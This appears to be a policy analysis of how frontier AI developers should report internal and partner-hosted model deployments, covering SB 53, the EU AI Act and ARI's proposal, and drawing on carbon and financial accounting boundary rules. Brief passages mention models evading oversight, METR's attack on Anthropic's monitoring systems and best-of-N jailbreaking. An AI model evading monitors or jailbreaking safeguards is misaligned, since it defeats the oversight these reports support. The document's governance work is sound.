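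The developer must summarise "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so it might have nothing to send for a quarter in which it assessed nothing. Its published safety framework limits this freedom, because the framework must explain how the developer assesses and manages that risk, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the developer must follow it. The framework must also cover decisions to use a model "extensively internally", though Kwon and Casper note that the act doesn't define "extensively".

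The public doesn't see the summaries. California's Office of Emergency Services may share them only with staff who need to know, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to them. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual report on critical safety incidents, but the act doesn't require a similar report on internal use.

New York will also require confidential quarterly summaries once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Kwon and Casper, writing before New York's final amendments, found the same weaknesses in both states' laws. The developer sends a summary without the underlying test data, and neither law specifies which changes to a system require an update between reports. In-house systems can change continuously because they have no customers who need a stable version, so a quarterly summary may soon be out of date.

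The European rules work better for models that are also on sale. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of measures that providers can follow to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must describe in a model report how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Charnock and colleagues note that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what information about internal deployments a developer should disclose. According to Kwon and Casper, the Code requires detailed capability assessments only when a company releases a system externally, while high-level policy documents are enough for a system that stays in-house.

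A model that never leaves the developer can still come under the AI Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission treats using a model for some internal processes as placing it on the market. According to a recital in the Act, this applies when the process is essential to providing a product or service to others, or affects people's rights.

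An unreleased model that screened the developer's own job applicants in Germany would affect their rights, so it would count. A model that only suggested experiments to researchers probably wouldn't. A model that generated training data for the next commercial release is harder to classify, because this is plainly development work, but the developer may be unable to make the release without it.

### What an internal-use report could contain

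Charnock and colleagues propose fifteen questions for developers, in four categories, and give priority to one question from each.

| Category | What the developer would report | Priority item |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to its public models, scores on benchmarks relevant to AI research, share of in-house computing the models use, and how their abilities differ from those of public models | How their abilities differ from those of public models |
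| Usage | Kinds of task, how long the models work without human steering, and how much of their effect on training a human expert reviews | Share of changes to the training pipeline that an expert reviews, and how |
| Safety mitigations | Safeguards, attempts to defeat them, and scores on tests of misalignment and ease of monitoring | Safeguards in place |
| Governance | Banned uses, rules for staff, worrying behaviour the developer watches for, how it revises its practices, and who has access | Worrying behaviour it watches for, and planned responses |

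Charnock and colleagues chose the four priority items because each offers a large benefit at little cost or risk to the company. The share of changes that an expert reviews is probably the most useful item, since an auditor could check the figure against the company's records, whereas a developer could answer the question about safeguards with generalities. Charnock and colleagues accept that the review figure might expose gaps in oversight and suggest that it may belong in a private report.

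One proposal is for developers to report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The report would be separate rather than a chapter in each system card, because a document tied to a product launch can miss research that doesn't lead directly to that product.

The list doesn't include the number of internal deployments. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for it and ranked it below questions about tasks and autonomy. But they expect much of the initial cost to come from "constructing and reconciling an inventory" of the models in use. The developer would therefore already have an inventory and could report the number with little extra work.

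### Trade secrets, racing and checking the answers

Developers could object that even general answers give away trade secrets. A sudden rise in the computing power used for an unreleased model could reveal a new training run well before launch. A description of where AI fits into the training process could show rivals how to copy it. Publication might also speed up a race if one company saw another shift its computing towards automated research and felt it had to follow.

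Charnock and colleagues would deal with both problems by giving the public a general summary and giving regulators or trusted evaluators the details in confidence. Developers could also delay publication, or report computing use in a form that hides the raw amounts. Some already disclose this kind of information. OpenAI, for instance, has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding model, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

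Charnock and colleagues also argue that the risk of racing is minimal because regulators would have better oversight. This reply is weak because oversight of one company doesn't stop a rival from reacting to a published figure. Keeping the figure confidential is a better answer, but then the public has to trust that someone competent is reading it.

Charnock and colleagues concede that a regulator may be unable to tell whether developers' answers are true, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later count against them. Kwon and Casper are less reassured because they think regulators can't independently find out which internal systems exist, and so need information that only oversight could compel.

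Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a risk report covering February and March 2026. Charnock and colleagues describe the report, published in May, as the first cross-company assessment of risk from internal deployment. In a separate exercise, METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not have reported these in a summary of its own because it didn't know about them. But SB 53 doesn't require this kind of outside evaluation, so a developer with more to hide could refuse it.

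Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants a federal reporting requirement. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published in October, describes an ARI framework that would give the federal government more insight into AI's role in building new models. The timing matters because President Trump had set up a task force on October 4 with 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

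ARI's August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, sets out how such a duty could work. It would apply to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would report every quarter on how far they had automated their AI research, and again within four business days of discovering a material change. The proposal is based on the US rule that listed companies file quarterly accounts and report major events promptly.

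The filings would mainly report figures that an examiner can audit, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person checks. Developers' own estimates of how many researcher hours AI saves would only supplement these figures. The blueprint also sets conditions for meaningful human oversight, which a supervisor who receives more output than anyone could assess would not meet.

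ARI answers the trade-secret objection much as Charnock and colleagues do. The filings would be confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests, with public summaries only for safety, evaluation and oversight. The government would publish combined figures for the industry, and no developer would face a penalty merely for a truthful disclosure. Confidentiality also reduces the danger of racing, because rivals would not see each other's figures. Combined figures from a handful of companies could still reveal confidential information, particularly if only one company had changed course.

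The blueprint also counts internal use as deployment. Its safety standards and government examinations would apply regardless of who used a model or where, so a developer could not avoid them by classifying a contractor or early customer as an insider. The quarterly filings would still need to distinguish the developer from its partners, because they cover the automation of the developer's own research, and a partner might do part of that research.

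### Where the inside ends

Contractors who write training examples or test a model are legally separate from the developer, but they work on its instructions. They therefore count as internal, as does a host that stores a model on the developer's behalf. Even if they are third parties under SB 53, the exception for development and evaluation will usually cover their access. That changes if a contractor may also use the model to serve its other clients.

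Affiliates are harder to classify because SB 53 leaves open whether a subsidiary is a third party, and "developing organization" could mean one company or a whole corporate group. The privileged-task definition makes the legal structure less important. A subsidiary that generates training data for its parent's next model is doing part of the parent's research, so a report on that research should include the subsidiary's work.

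A cloud host's engineers may be able to reach the machines that hold an unreleased model, but repairing a server isn't using the model. If the host let its staff try the model on their own software, the developer would have a third-party user. The engineers' access matters for security whether or not they use the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest describing who has access by giving the approximate number and seniority of employees. A developer could report those figures accurately and still leave out every contractor and host engineer who could copy the weights.

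Read strictly, the word "exclusively" in the definition would mean that the models METR examined stopped being internally deployed as soon as METR, an outside evaluator, got access, even though the companies' own use hadn't changed. A sensible version of the definition would ignore access given only for testing.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a voluntary federal scheme under which developers can give government testers a model for up to 30 days before release. SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report at that stage if officials only test the model, because testing counts as evaluation.

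### Access for the "primary purpose" of evaluation

Selected early customers are the hardest to classify, because they often use a model and assess it at the same time. SB 53's exception covers only access whose "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. The relevant purpose seems to be the developer's, since the developer makes the model available. A court would probably infer that purpose from the terms of access, such as whether the partner must run tests, pays for access, and may keep the results for its own business.

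Suppose a developer gives an unreleased model to twelve security firms for two months. The firms run it on their clients' software, keep what they find, and send the developer a monthly note about the model's mistakes. The notes are useful, but nearly all the activity is ordinary work for clients, so the main purpose is use. The developer must therefore provide a transparency report by the time the first firm gets access. If the developer instead paid the firms to attack the model's safeguards and report the results, the exception would apply, even if a firm happened to find a flaw in a client's software.

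Because the definition refers to "a third party", giving just one of the twelve firms mainly commercial access is enough to make the release a deployment, even if the other eleven are evaluators.

The exception makes sense because a large developer's report must cover the role of outside evaluators. If giving evaluators the model triggered the report, the developer would have to publish it before the evaluators had done their work.

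But a broad reading of the exception would leave a gap in disclosure. Exempt access isn't deployment, and a partner's work with the model isn't clearly the developer's internal use, so a partner could rely on the model for months without that use appearing in a transparency report or a quarterly summary. Only the duty to report critical safety incidents would clearly still apply, because it doesn't depend on deployment. The gap could be wider in Illinois, where the exception will also cover research, because a security firm could plausibly call much of its ordinary work research.

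### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview first to its own staff and then to selected partners. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before opening the model to wide internal use. Staff then used it widely during the later stages of its development, and Anthropic estimated an average fourfold gain in their productivity.

Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek news report that draws on CNBC, describes Mythos as an advanced cybersecurity model that Anthropic offered to a limited number of partners through a programme called Project Glasswing.

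Mythos Preview stopped being internally deployed under the exclusive definition when the first partner received it for the partner's own work, unless Anthropic's in-house version was a separate system. Under the privileged-task definition, it remained internally deployed as long as Anthropic used it to build AI. The second result makes more sense, because giving a partner access to the model did not make Anthropic's own use of it any safer.

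Whether Project Glasswing was a deployment under SB 53 depends on its main purpose. If the partners ran the model on their own software to find security flaws, they were using it, and any feedback they gave Anthropic was probably secondary. Anthropic would then have had to publish a transparency report by the time the first partner got access, if training the model took more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below that figure doesn't establish whether this one did.

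The classification may have made little practical difference, because Anthropic published a system card and a separate risk report while the model was still unavailable to the public. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed detailed benchmark results and a significant leap in cyber capabilities before release. The system card could have served as the transparency report if it appeared by the time the first partner got access. A developer that relied on the exception could have waited until general release to publish anything.

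Limited releases have since become more common, and the US government has become involved in them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and a limited set of approved organisations, chosen by unpublished criteria. Reporter.gr relays CNBC's account of a plan that could let the White House decide which companies get early access. However, a White House official said that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided on their own releases.

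Government approval of the recipients wouldn't remove a developer's duty under SB 53, because the developer would still be the one making the model available. If the approved organisations used GPT-5.6 for their own work and the model was above the compute threshold, OpenAI's report was due at the start of the two weeks.

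## Ownership and control in carbon and financial reporting

Accountants have long had to decide whether a subsidiary or close partner counts as part of a company. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has to decide which businesses' profits and debts to combine with its own, and a company that reports its greenhouse-gas emissions has to decide whose power stations and lorries to count. The entities and operations that a company reports as its own fall within what accountants call its organisational boundary.

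The Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, a partnership of businesses, governments and non-profit groups, publishes the most widely used boundary rules for emissions in its Corporate Standard. According to the GHG Protocol's *Standard Development Plan* (2026), the international climate-disclosure standard IFRS S2 requires companies to follow the Corporate Standard, and more than 40 jurisdictions are adopting IFRS S2 or have proposed to. IFRS 10 is the main international boundary rule for profits and debts.

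These rules cover emissions and money, so the comparisons with AI deployments below are analogies, not statements of the law. Of the works discussed, only Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) is about AI.

### Three ways to draw the boundary

The current edition of the Corporate Standard, published in 2004, lets a company choose among three approaches.

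Under the equity share approach, a company counts emissions in proportion to its economic interest in an operation, which is normally its percentage ownership. The owner of 30% of a power station counts 30% of the station's emissions.

Under the financial control approach, a company counts all of an operation's emissions if it can direct the operation's financial and operating policies for economic gain. It generally counts nothing from an operation it partly owns but doesn't control. A company can have financial control with less than half the shares, because economic substance matters more than legal form.

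Under the operational control approach, a company counts all of an operation's emissions if it has "full authority to introduce and implement its operating policies" there. The company that runs the site nearly always has this authority. It doesn't need the final say on every decision. For example, the other owners may still have to approve large investments.

Operational control doesn't depend on ownership. Deloitte's guide *Control Approach* gives the example of a general partner that has a 1% economic interest in a partnership but makes its operating decisions, and therefore counts all the partnership's emissions. A company can also gain operational control through a contract, without owning any shares. Operational control is therefore the easiest of the three approaches to apply to AI developers and hosts, since most of them have a contract with each other but no jointly owned business.

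### A service with two owners

Suppose a developer and a hospital group set up a joint company to sell a medical chatbot. The developer owns 40% and runs the service. The hospital group owns 60%, sets the budget and prices, and has financial control. The chatbot processes 10 billion tokens a day. If the two owners reported tokens the way companies report emissions, their figures would depend on which accounting approach they used.

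| Approach | Developer reports | Hospital group reports |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 4 billion | 6 billion |
| Financial control | 0 | 10 billion |
| Operational control | 10 billion | 0 |

Each approach gives the right total of 10 billion if both owners use the same one. But the 2004 standard lets each company choose. If the developer chose operational control and the hospital group chose financial control, a regulator adding up their reports would get 20 billion, or zero if they chose the other way round.

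The 2004 standard allows some double counting in voluntary reports if companies disclose which approach they used. It says double counting needs to be avoided in emissions trading and in certain mandatory government programmes. An AI law that required usage figures would be closer to those programmes, so it would have to set one approach for everyone.

Deloitte's worked examples include similar splits. In one, a company holds 75% of a joint venture through a subsidiary and has financial control, but the partner with the other 25% sets the operating policies. The majority owner counts all the venture's emissions under the financial control approach and none under the operational control approach.

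When two owners share financial control of a venture, each counts its equity share, even under the financial control approach. Under the operational control approach, neither owner counts anything if the venture's own managers set its operating policies. Applied to AI, that rule would leave a joint company with independent management out of both owners' reports. The company might not have to report for itself under SB 53 either, because it has trained no frontier model.

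Equity share works for totals, since a developer with a 40% stake can report 40% of the tokens. It doesn't work for events such as the theft of model weights, which can't sensibly be divided by ownership. For incidents and transparency reports, a law needs either one of the control approaches or a rule that makes both owners report in full.

### Why regulators usually choose the operator

According to the 2004 standard, governments usually require the company with operational control to report, because it is generally the one that must comply with regulation. Operators also have better access to the data. The oil company BP, which reported by equity share, had to get figures from other operators or calculate them from activity data. A developer with a minority stake in an AI service would likewise have to ask the operator for token counts.

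One advantage of financial control is that outsiders can check it. Auditors already examine a company's list of subsidiaries, so anyone can compare that list with the operations in its emissions report. A company using operational control may have no comparable list, which makes it hard to show that its report is complete. The same would be true of AI deployments, because a developer's accounts show which companies it owns but not every server on which its staff run a model.

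The approaches also serve different readers. An investor who wants to know what a company might have to pay for will prefer equity share or financial control, because the owners often bear the cost. A safety regulator is more likely to prefer operational control, because it identifies the company that can change how the system is run.

### Reporting what partners do

Carbon reporting has a separate category for activities outside the boundary. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from a company's own operations, and scope 2 covers emissions from the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers the other emissions in its value chain, including those of suppliers, customers and businesses it has invested in. In the chatbot example, a developer using financial control would report none of the joint company's direct emissions in scope 1, but it would report 40% of them in scope 3 as an investment.

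The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard* (2011) sorts these indirect emissions into categories, several of which resemble ways of distributing a model.

| Arrangement | Who would report the usage as direct | Nearest scope 3 category for another company |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct service | Developer | Purchased services, for the customer |
| 2. Cloud copy | Cloud provider | Franchises, for the developer |
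| 3. API resale | Developer | Purchased services, for the reseller |
| 4. Hosted fine-tune | Developer | Purchased services, for the customer |
| 5. Weight transfer | Partner | Processing or use of sold products, for the developer |
| 6. Open download | Whoever runs the model | Use of sold products, for the developer |

A franchise is a separate company that operates under another company's brand, such as a locally owned burger restaurant. The brand's owner usually has no shares in the restaurant and doesn't control it, so it reports the restaurant's emissions in scope 3 rather than as direct emissions. A copy of Claude in the cloud is similar, because AWS runs the service and customers buy it under the Claude name. Under the "use of sold products" category, a carmaker must report the exhaust from cars that its customers drive. A developer that hands over model weights is in a similar position,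 since other people decide how much to use them.

One company's scope 3 emissions are another company's direct emissions, so scope 3 involves double counting by design. The double counting is accepted because several companies can influence the same emissions. For example, a carmaker can design a more efficient engine and a driver can drive less, so a report from only one of them would leave out the other's part.

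Labeling usage as direct or indirect prevents double counting when two companies report the same usage. If AWS processed a billion tokens a day with Claude, it would report them as direct usage and Anthropic would report the same billion as indirect. A regulator could add up only the direct figures to get the market total, or add Anthropic's direct and indirect figures to see how widely Claude was used. This is the part of carbon reporting that transfers best to AI, because it lets a developer report on resellers and cloud hosts without claiming to run their services.

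### The case against value-chain figures

Michael Gillenwater thinks scope 3 is badly flawed, and in *What is GHG Accounting?* (2025) he calls its boundaries "ambiguously expansive and massively overlapping". No objective rule determines where a value chain ends, so nobody can tell whether a report is complete. For example, people wash cotton socks in hot water, so the emissions from their water heaters fall in the cotton farmer's downstream value chain. The farmer has no influence on those heaters and no data about them.

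Gillenwater also objects that the figures can't support comparisons between companies, although investors and customers use them that way. Many companies estimate emissions from their spending, and such an estimate may not change when a supplier becomes cleaner. An AI developer could have the same problem if it estimated usage on a partner's cloud from its share of the revenue. If the price per token halved while usage doubled, the estimate would not change.

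The best reply is that rough figures can serve the purpose of the Scope 3 Standard. Its primary goal, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), is to help companies understand their whole value chain and concentrate on the largest opportunities for reductions. A carmaker doesn't need an exact number to learn that most of its emissions come from people driving its cars and not from its factories.

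This reply answers the complaint about influence, because a company may be able to affect emissions it doesn't control. But it doesn't justify comparing one company with another, and the Protocol's own draft objectives for the revised Corporate Standard now include more comparable reporting.

AI usage should be easier to measure than some of the activities covered by carbon reporting, such as customers' use of hot water to wash socks. A cloud provider counts tokens in order to bill for them, so a developer could report the provider's count instead of an estimate. Once a partner has the weights, however, the developer may have no way to measure usage, and for an open download there may be no customer to ask. A sensible AI rule would require usage figures for hosts and large licensees and accept a description of the channel for everything else.

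### Rewriting the Corporate Standard

The Protocol is revising the 2004 rules. The draft would abolish equity share and require companies to report on the basis of control, and it recommends financial control. In 2023, only 2% of the companies that disclosed emissions through CDP, an environmental reporting platform, used equity share.

The definition of financial control would also become simpler. A company would have financial control of a business if it included that business in its consolidated financial statements under its existing accounting standard. Equity-method investments, in which a company has influence but not control, would go into scope 3. The working group expects the change to make reports easier to compare and more compatible with programmes that start from the financial accounts.

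Financial accounts can leave out operations that a company runs for somebody else. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 2, Meeting #11* (2025) warns that the financial and operational boundaries may differ significantly. The working group therefore proposed an additional disclosure of emissions that a company controls operationally but not financially. A company could still use operational control instead of the whole scheme, but would have to explain why.

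Members then debated whether to add the extra emissions to the company's total. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 2, Meeting #12* (March 2026) records that 10 of 14 respondents preferred to keep them separate. One member argued that mixing the two approaches would make it hard to track progress towards targets set under only one of them. Staff added that a merged figure would create problems for outside programmes that require a single approach.

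Under the wording put to the full group in July, a company would make the separate disclosure if doing so "enables the organization to provide a fair representation" of its emissions. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #7* (2026), one member preferred an earlier version, which applied when financial control failed to give a fair picture. That member thought the earlier test was more objective and easier to audit. The objection is a good one because a company that would rather not disclose something can nearly always argue that its report is fair without it.

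The wording still won majority support. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #8* (2026), from August, give the final count as 29 of 49 members fully in support, 9 wanting minor edits, 7 opposed and 4 abstaining. The wording is only a recommendation within a working draft. The Protocol planned to consult the public on the revised standard in 2026. It now expects to do so in the second quarter of 2027 and to publish in late 2028, mainly because it is developing the standard jointly with the International Organization for Standardization.

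For the medical chatbot, the draft would have the developer report a main total of zero and disclose the 10 billion tokens separately. The hospital group would include them in its own total. A regulator could then add the main totals without double counting and still see that the developer ran the service. The separate disclosure wouldn't apply to Claude on Bedrock, because Anthropic neither owns nor runs that operation. Anthropic's figure would belong in the indirect layer.

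The draft also replaces "full authority" with a test of practical power. When several companies are involved, the one with the "greatest power or practical ability" to direct policies, daily activities or emissions-related decisions would have operational control, even when no company has full authority. But one member pointed out that different companies may set the policies and manage the daily work, and another said that operational control is hard to prove without evidence such as ownership. The developer of a hosted model may decide how it behaves while the host decides who can use it, so the companies could easily disagree about whose power is greater.

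### Leasing and outsourcing

AI developers rent many of their servers, and the working group has found rented assets particularly difficult. It is considering three options for deciding when a company counts a leased asset's emissions as its own: when the asset appears on the company's balance sheet, when the company has the right to use the asset, or according to a test that depends on which control approach the company has chosen. When members ranked the options in August, 11 put the right of use first, and 8 put each of the other two first.

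Some members worry that the balance-sheet option would let companies lower their reported direct emissions, without emitting less, by leasing equipment instead of owning it. Accounting rules also exempt short-term leases from the balance sheet. An AI rule based on server ownership would have a more serious version of this weakness, because even a developer's direct service often runs on servers that someone else owns. A better test is whether the developer has the right to use the servers for its own service.

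Outsourcing can also distort trends. Suppose Anthropic processed 100 billion tokens a day on its own platform, and customers then moved 30 billion of them to Bedrock. Anthropic's direct usage would fall by 30%, even though total use of Claude had not changed. The carbon working group would have companies recalculate earlier figures as if the outsourcing had already happened, so that they could be compared with later ones. In August, 19 of 36 members wanted to require this and 11 to recommend it. Most also supported recommending a recalculation threshold of no more than 5% of a scope's total emissions. A similar rule for AI would stop a change of host from looking like a fall in demand, provided that the developer had records detailed enough to recalculate the earlier figures.

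### The IFRS 10 test

The revised carbon standard would follow the financial accounts, so the companies a carbon report covers would depend largely on how accountants decide which companies to include in those accounts. Under IFRS 10, which the International Accounting Standards Board issued in 2011, an investor controls another entity if it has power over the entity, its returns from the entity vary with the entity's performance, and it can use its power to affect those returns.

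Power means a present ability to direct the activities that most affect the entity's returns. A majority of votes usually provides it, but a contract can too. Variable returns include dividends, fees and losses. The link between power and returns excludes people who decide on someone else's behalf. A fund manager may have wide powers over a fund, but if investors can easily dismiss the manager and pay only an ordinary fee, the manager is their agent and doesn't control the fund.

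The test is this elaborate because companies had learned to get around simpler ones, for example by using special-purpose entities. These are companies set up for one narrow task, such as holding a group of loans. The founders can fix nearly all of the entity's decisions in advance, so that shareholder votes hardly matter, and give the shares to an outsider. The American energy company Enron used such entities to keep debts out of its accounts before it collapsed in 2001. It could treat some of them as independent under the US rules of the time if outsiders supplied as little as 3% of the capital.

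International rules then had one test for ordinary subsidiaries, based on the power to govern, and another for special-purpose entities, which gave more weight to risks and rewards. Companies applied the tests inconsistently, and the 2008 financial crisis drew attention to risks that banks had kept in entities outside their accounts. IFRS 10 replaced both tests with one.

An AI developer could copy the technique by setting up an independent company, giving the shares to a charitable trust, and signing a contract that requires the company to run the developer's model and pay the developer nearly all its profit. A rule based on share ownership would treat the new company as a separate partner. Under IFRS 10, an accountant would ask who designed the company, who can make the decisions the contract leaves open, and who gains or loses from the results. The developer would probably have to consolidate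 it. SB 53 defines an affiliate by control but doesn't define control, so a similar test would be useful.

When two investors direct different activities of a company, the one whose activities most affect its returns has power over it under IFRS 10. In the medical chatbot's joint company, the hospital group sets prices and budgets, while the developer runs the service. If returns depended mainly on how well the developer ran the service, the developer might have to consolidate the company despite owning only 40%. The developer's figure under financial control would then rise from zero to 10 billion tokens, with no change in the contract or shareholdings.

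IFRS 10 has an exception for investment entities, such as many funds, which generally record the companies they control at market value instead of consolidating them. Under the carbon draft, these companies' emissions would go into scope 3, where some working-group members worry the emissions would get less scrutiny. A fund that controlled an AI laboratory could likewise leave the laboratory's deployments out of its figures, though the laboratory would still have to report them.

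### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

The large cloud companies own stakes in the developers whose models they sell. In March 2025, the New York Times reported from court filings that Google owned 14% of Anthropic and had no voting rights or board seats. By the end of 2024, Amazon had committed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, part of it to be paid later, and described its stake as a minority one. According to both companies, Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. Later share issues may have changed these percentages.

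On those facts, none of the three investors controlled the developer it invested in. Google's stake came with no votes, so Google had no power as IFRS 10 defines it. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, kept the right to appoint OpenAI's board, and Microsoft accounted for its stake using the equity method. These companies use US accounting rules, which differ from IFRS 10 in detail but lead to the same result here.

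Ownership stakes would therefore do little to settle who reports on a copy of a model in a partner's cloud. They would also assign reporting to the wrong company. Under the equity share approach, Google would have to report 14% of the usage on Anthropic's own platform because it owns part of Anthropic. Anthropic would report nothing for Claude on Google's servers because it owns no part of Google's cloud. A developer disclosure rule needs to make the company that trained the model report on the places where people use it.

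IFRS 10 can't be used to decide whether Anthropic controls its model deployments on Amazon Bedrock, because the standard deals with control of an entity. Bedrock is a service inside Amazon, and Anthropic has no subsidiary there to consolidate. Anthropic's income from Bedrock varies with sales, but that alone doesn't give it control of the service.

An ownership rule would consequently treat very similar services differently.

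| Service | Trained by | Run by | Developer's own deployment under an ownership rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Google's cloud | Google | Google | Yes |
| Claude on Google's cloud | Anthropic | Google | No |
| Claude on Bedrock | Anthropic | Amazon | No |
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud | OpenAI | Microsoft | No |

A business can buy Gemini and Claude through the same Google account and use them for the same work. If it sent a billion tokens a day to each, Google would report the Gemini tokens as that model's developer, but Anthropic would report none of the Claude tokens. If Google then bought all of Anthropic, the Claude tokens would also count as the developer's own usage, though the customer might not notice any difference.

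Google can order its own cloud division to hand over logs or withdraw a model, while Anthropic has to rely on its contract. This is a good reason to give the two developers different duties to investigate, but not to leave Claude's usage out of Anthropic's disclosures, especially since Anthropic gets nearly half its revenue through cloud companies.

Gillenwater's proposed replacement for scope 3 could correct this by extending each industry's boundary far enough to allow a fair comparison between companies that outsource as much as possible and those that outsource as little as possible. Google serves Gemini from its own cloud, so a comparable boundary for Anthropic would include the copies of Claude that Google and Amazon run. Gillenwater would also limit the boundary to close connections and to processes that most companies could identify and measure. Copies run by cloud partners meet both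 conditions, but most downloaded copies of open models would not meet the second.

Under this approach, someone still has to decide which activities a fully integrated AI company would carry out. Google also puts Gemini into its own office software, so using Google as the example might bring business products built on Claude inside Anthropic's boundary. Gillenwater expects such disputes and would have industry groups draft the boundaries, with a standard-setter free to reject them. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, such a group would consist mostly of the companies the boundary was meant to bind, so a regulator would have to take a larger role in setting it.

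### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier AI regulation to apply to the large businesses that develop the most powerful systems. They would identify these businesses by features such as total spending on AI research and development. The law would then not depend on whether each new model had crossed a threshold.

They argue, in part, that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations supports this argument. A rule based on research spending would cover Anthropic whether or not a particular model reached that threshold, and would exempt a small company that fine-tuned a large model.

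Their other main argument is that many risks come from how a company behaves as a whole. Weak security can expose all of its models, and the company may use a model in its own research long before it has a product to report on. Duties to secure model weights, manage internal use and protect whistleblowers therefore fit a company better than a model. Bank supervisors similarly examine the whole bank as well as its individual loans.

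A spending test would also be useful for partner deployments because it could cover Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which all spend heavily on their own AI research, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. A cloud provider running a large deployment of another developer's model would then be regulated itself, whereas under SB 53 a cloud provider that has trained no frontier model has no reporting duties.

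A law that specifies which companies it regulates must also specify which deployments each one reports. If it regulates both Anthropic and Amazon, for example, it has to assign Claude on Bedrock to one of them or to both. A threshold based on research spending would exclude smaller hosts and resellers that do little research, even if they served millions of people. A company could also stay below the threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries, unless the law counted the whole group together. Counting the group together would require a definition of control, which IFRS 10 could supply for subsidiaries but not for a model that one independent company runs for another.

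## Who controls a model that runs on a partner's servers

Anthropic owns no part of Amazon's cloud, but it decides which safeguards Claude must have there. Amazon keeps the records and holds the copy of Claude that answers customers. Neither company has complete control, so a boundary rule based on control must specify which of these powers count.

### Seven powers

Control over a hosted model includes at least seven powers. A company *holds the weights* if it has the copy used to answer customers' requests. Developers nearly always keep a copy of their own models, so having any copy would not distinguish arrangements. A company *runs inference* if it operates the servers and software that produce the answers. It *chooses the safeguards* if it decides which filters and classifiers check requests and answers. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as likely attempts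 to build a weapon. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights don't count as safeguards here, because they go wherever the weights go.

A company *sees prompts and outputs* if its staff or monitoring software can read them. It *admits and removes customers* if it decides who may use the model. It *updates or withdraws a version* if it can change which version customers get or stop offering one. It *sets the terms of use* if customers have to accept its rules for using the model.

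The list leaves out price, although developers often set it. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* (archived copy), customers who use Claude on other companies' clouds pay the cloud provider at Anthropic's current rates. The price affects how much people use Claude, but not what Claude will do for them or who can stop it.

### Claude on Amazon Bedrock

On Bedrock, AWS holds the weights and runs inference. AWS keeps a separate account for each model developer in every region where it offers the service, and only the Bedrock team operates them.

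Anthropic and AWS share control of the safeguards. Anthropic designates its most capable models as "Covered Models", and Claude Fable 5.2 has been on the list since November 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the policies for these models apply on every cloud, and that Anthropic's usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems cover all traffic. When Fable 5 launched on Bedrock in June 2026, AWS said that harmful requests about topics such as cybersecurity and biology would go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifiers presumably reach AWS with the rest of Anthropic's software, which would explain how Anthropic can apply them to traffic it can't read.

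AWS does the longer-term monitoring for abuse. Some attacks can be detected only by keeping many requests and comparing them. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may read whatever the classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only flagged traffic and analyses it automatically. AWS shares none of this material with the developers.

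AWS used to describe its abuse detection as fully automated, with no human review. Its staff now review flagged traffic because some developers, including Anthropic, require it as a condition of access to their models.

InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) describes the original terms, which were in place for a few days. Customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. The security researcher Chris Farris objected that customers had chosen Bedrock because it stood between them and the model developers. A German user called the condition a deal breaker.

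That requirement no longer exists. AWS now shares no content with model developers, even if a customer has left the old data-sharing setting on. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* also says that retained Bedrock data stays in AWS. But the archived terms give Anthropic a right to retain and review data from covered models, including on cloud platforms. Anthropic may therefore still have a contractual right to see prompts that it cannot technically access.

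Depending on the customer, AWS or the customer may keep the record of what Claude did on Bedrock, or there may be no record. Anthropic is introducing a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let businesses store monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control. Until December 31, 2026, eligible Bedrock customers can use the Fable models with no data retention.

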